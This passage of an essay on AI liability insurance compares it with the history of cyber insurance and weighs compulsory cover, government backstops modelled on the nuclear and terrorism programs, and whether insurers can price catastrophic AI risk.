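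A shared record of incidents would help with all of this. Allen, the AIUC report and some critics of the insurance industry recommend one. Allen would model it on the US system in which pilots and air traffic controllers confidentially report near misses. To use the record for pricing, insurers would also need companies to report how much they use AI, including in years without incidents.

### The cyber insurance comparison

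Cyber insurance also began without a loss history. The first policies, in the late 1990s, had narrow cover and very low limits. Over the next two decades, ISO introduced exclusions that removed digital losses from ordinary policies, and specialist insurers began to cover those losses. Data breaches at Target, Sony, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers much of the data they needed to set prices. Abraham and Sharkey put US cyber insurance at $16.6 billion today and expect AI insurance to develop in the same way.

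The early years also show how much silent cover can cost. In 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, 28 times the largest limit that AIUC offers. The insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded. Merck won in two courts, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. In 2019 Lloyd's began requiring its insurers to state in each policy whether it covered cyber losses, and Allen wants regulators to require the same for AI.

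Allen doubts that AI insurers can wait 20 years for data. He also argues that AI losses will cluster more than cyber losses, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. This overstates the contrast, since the NotPetya cyberattack struck many companies at once, and Allen compares a failure of a shared AI model to the 2024 outage in which a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled computers around the world. The difference may be one of degree, with AI losses clustering more because thousands of companies depend on models from only a few developers.

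An insurer can limit this dependence by spreading its customers across developers. If no more than 50 of the 1,000 customers use the same model, a failure of that model costs at most $500 million. But the insurer has to know which model each customer uses, including models inside software from other suppliers. Spreading customers also wouldn't protect it from what the RAND study calls a legal shock, in which a court ruling makes a common practice unlawful for many companies at once.

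AI may make estimates out of date even for cyber insurers with years of data. Allen quotes William Altman of CyberCube, a risk modeling company, as saying that the cost of paying a team of hackers used to limit how many ransomware attacks were worth attempting. If AI does most of the work, criminals may attack small companies that weren't worth the effort before, and past claims from those companies will understate their risk.

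Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a more pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance. They found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, did little to check customers' security, and may have encouraged ransomware by paying ransoms. An insurer can make money this way without knowing which safeguards work, as long as its average premium is high enough. Its profits therefore aren't evidence that it has made customers safer.

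### Compulsory cover and government backstops

Several proposals for covering the largest AI losses would make insurance compulsory for developers or have the government share the cost. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants AI companies to carry compulsory liability insurance, as nuclear plants do. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes requiring it for certain uses of AI and making companies liable for some harms even if they weren't careless (strict liability). Compulsory cover reduces adverse selection because safer companies can't opt out, but insurers would still have to estimate the risk, and they might refuse to sell the required policies.

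Governments have stepped in before when insurers feared large clustered losses. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, which caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, insurers restricted terrorism cover until Congress agreed in 2002 to pay part of any future catastrophe. That program expires in 2027. FDD (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, proposes using its renewal to create a similar program for cyber losses, with a way to recover the government's costs afterward. In later comments, FDD (2026) warned that one software flaw found by AI could affect thousands of organizations at once, and that the market probably wouldn't solve this problem by itself.

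Allen prefers the system that Congress created in 1957 for nuclear accidents. Each plant operator buys its own insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a second layer, and the federal government backs both layers. The AIUC report suggests a version for AI with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

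This system has the advantage that operators pay for the second layer only after an accident, so nobody has to agree on the probability of a catastrophe beforehand. But about 100 reactors share the nuclear layer, and there are only a few leading AI developers. A $20 billion pool would cost five companies $4 billion each, compared with $200 million each for 100 companies, and the company responsible for the disaster might be unable to pay.

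A government backstop has an expected cost even in years without a disaster, although Allen says it would cost nothing if AI proves easy to insure, because it would never pay out. The AIUC report describes a severe AI event with $100 billion of direct losses but doesn't give its probability. If private insurance and a $20 billion pool paid first, the government would owe about $80 billion. The expected cost to the government would be $80 million a year if the annual chance of the event were 0.1%, and $800 million if it were 1%. If developers pay nothing for this protection, they have less reason to prevent the loss. The AIUC report raises this concern about the terrorism program, which it says works as a subsidy.

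Allen recommends collecting loss data before setting the terms of a backstop. Allen also recommends defining in law which events would qualify, to avoid a dispute like Merck's. Data on ordinary incidents could help Congress decide where the government's share should begin, but it would be much less useful for estimating the chance of the $100 billion event.

### Whether insurers can price catastrophic risk

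AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* identifies the lack of historical data as the main difficulty in insuring AI risks. It describes one proposed solution, the catastrophe bond, which insurers already use for natural disasters. Investors put up money in advance and earn high interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens.

Investors can buy such a bond without a precise estimate. If it pays five percentage points more than a safe investment and they would lose everything in a disaster, they come out ahead on average as long as the yearly chance of disaster is below about 5%. An investor who thinks that chance is between 0.1% and 3% doesn't need to narrow the range. The imprecision is expensive for the developer, which would pay about 50 times the expected loss if the true chance were 0.1%.

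Abraham and Sharkey think pessimism about AI insurance is unwarranted because the market has found ways to cover other new kinds of liability. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI safety risks in a way that leads companies to reduce them. A post by LawAI, a legal research institute, replies that insurance could do a lot to reduce harm, but only if policymakers intervene. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because insurers could sell a great deal of AI cover at a profit and still have little influence on catastrophic risk.

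This is because a premium reflects only the losses the insurer would pay. In the earlier release example, an insurer covers the first $100 million of a possible $1 trillion loss. If the chance of the loss is 0.1%, a safeguard that halves that chance reduces the expected loss by $500 million but the insurer's expected payout by only $50,000. Even with a perfect estimate, the insurer could offer the developer only a small discount for the safeguard. Human extinction is the extreme case because nobody would be left to sue, as Levine (2025) observes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*.

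An insurer could instead refuse to cover a developer that lacked certain safeguards, as AIUC does with its audits. It would then need evidence that the safeguards work, but not an accurate probability of catastrophe. The threat of refusal would matter only to a developer that wanted the cover or was legally required to have it.
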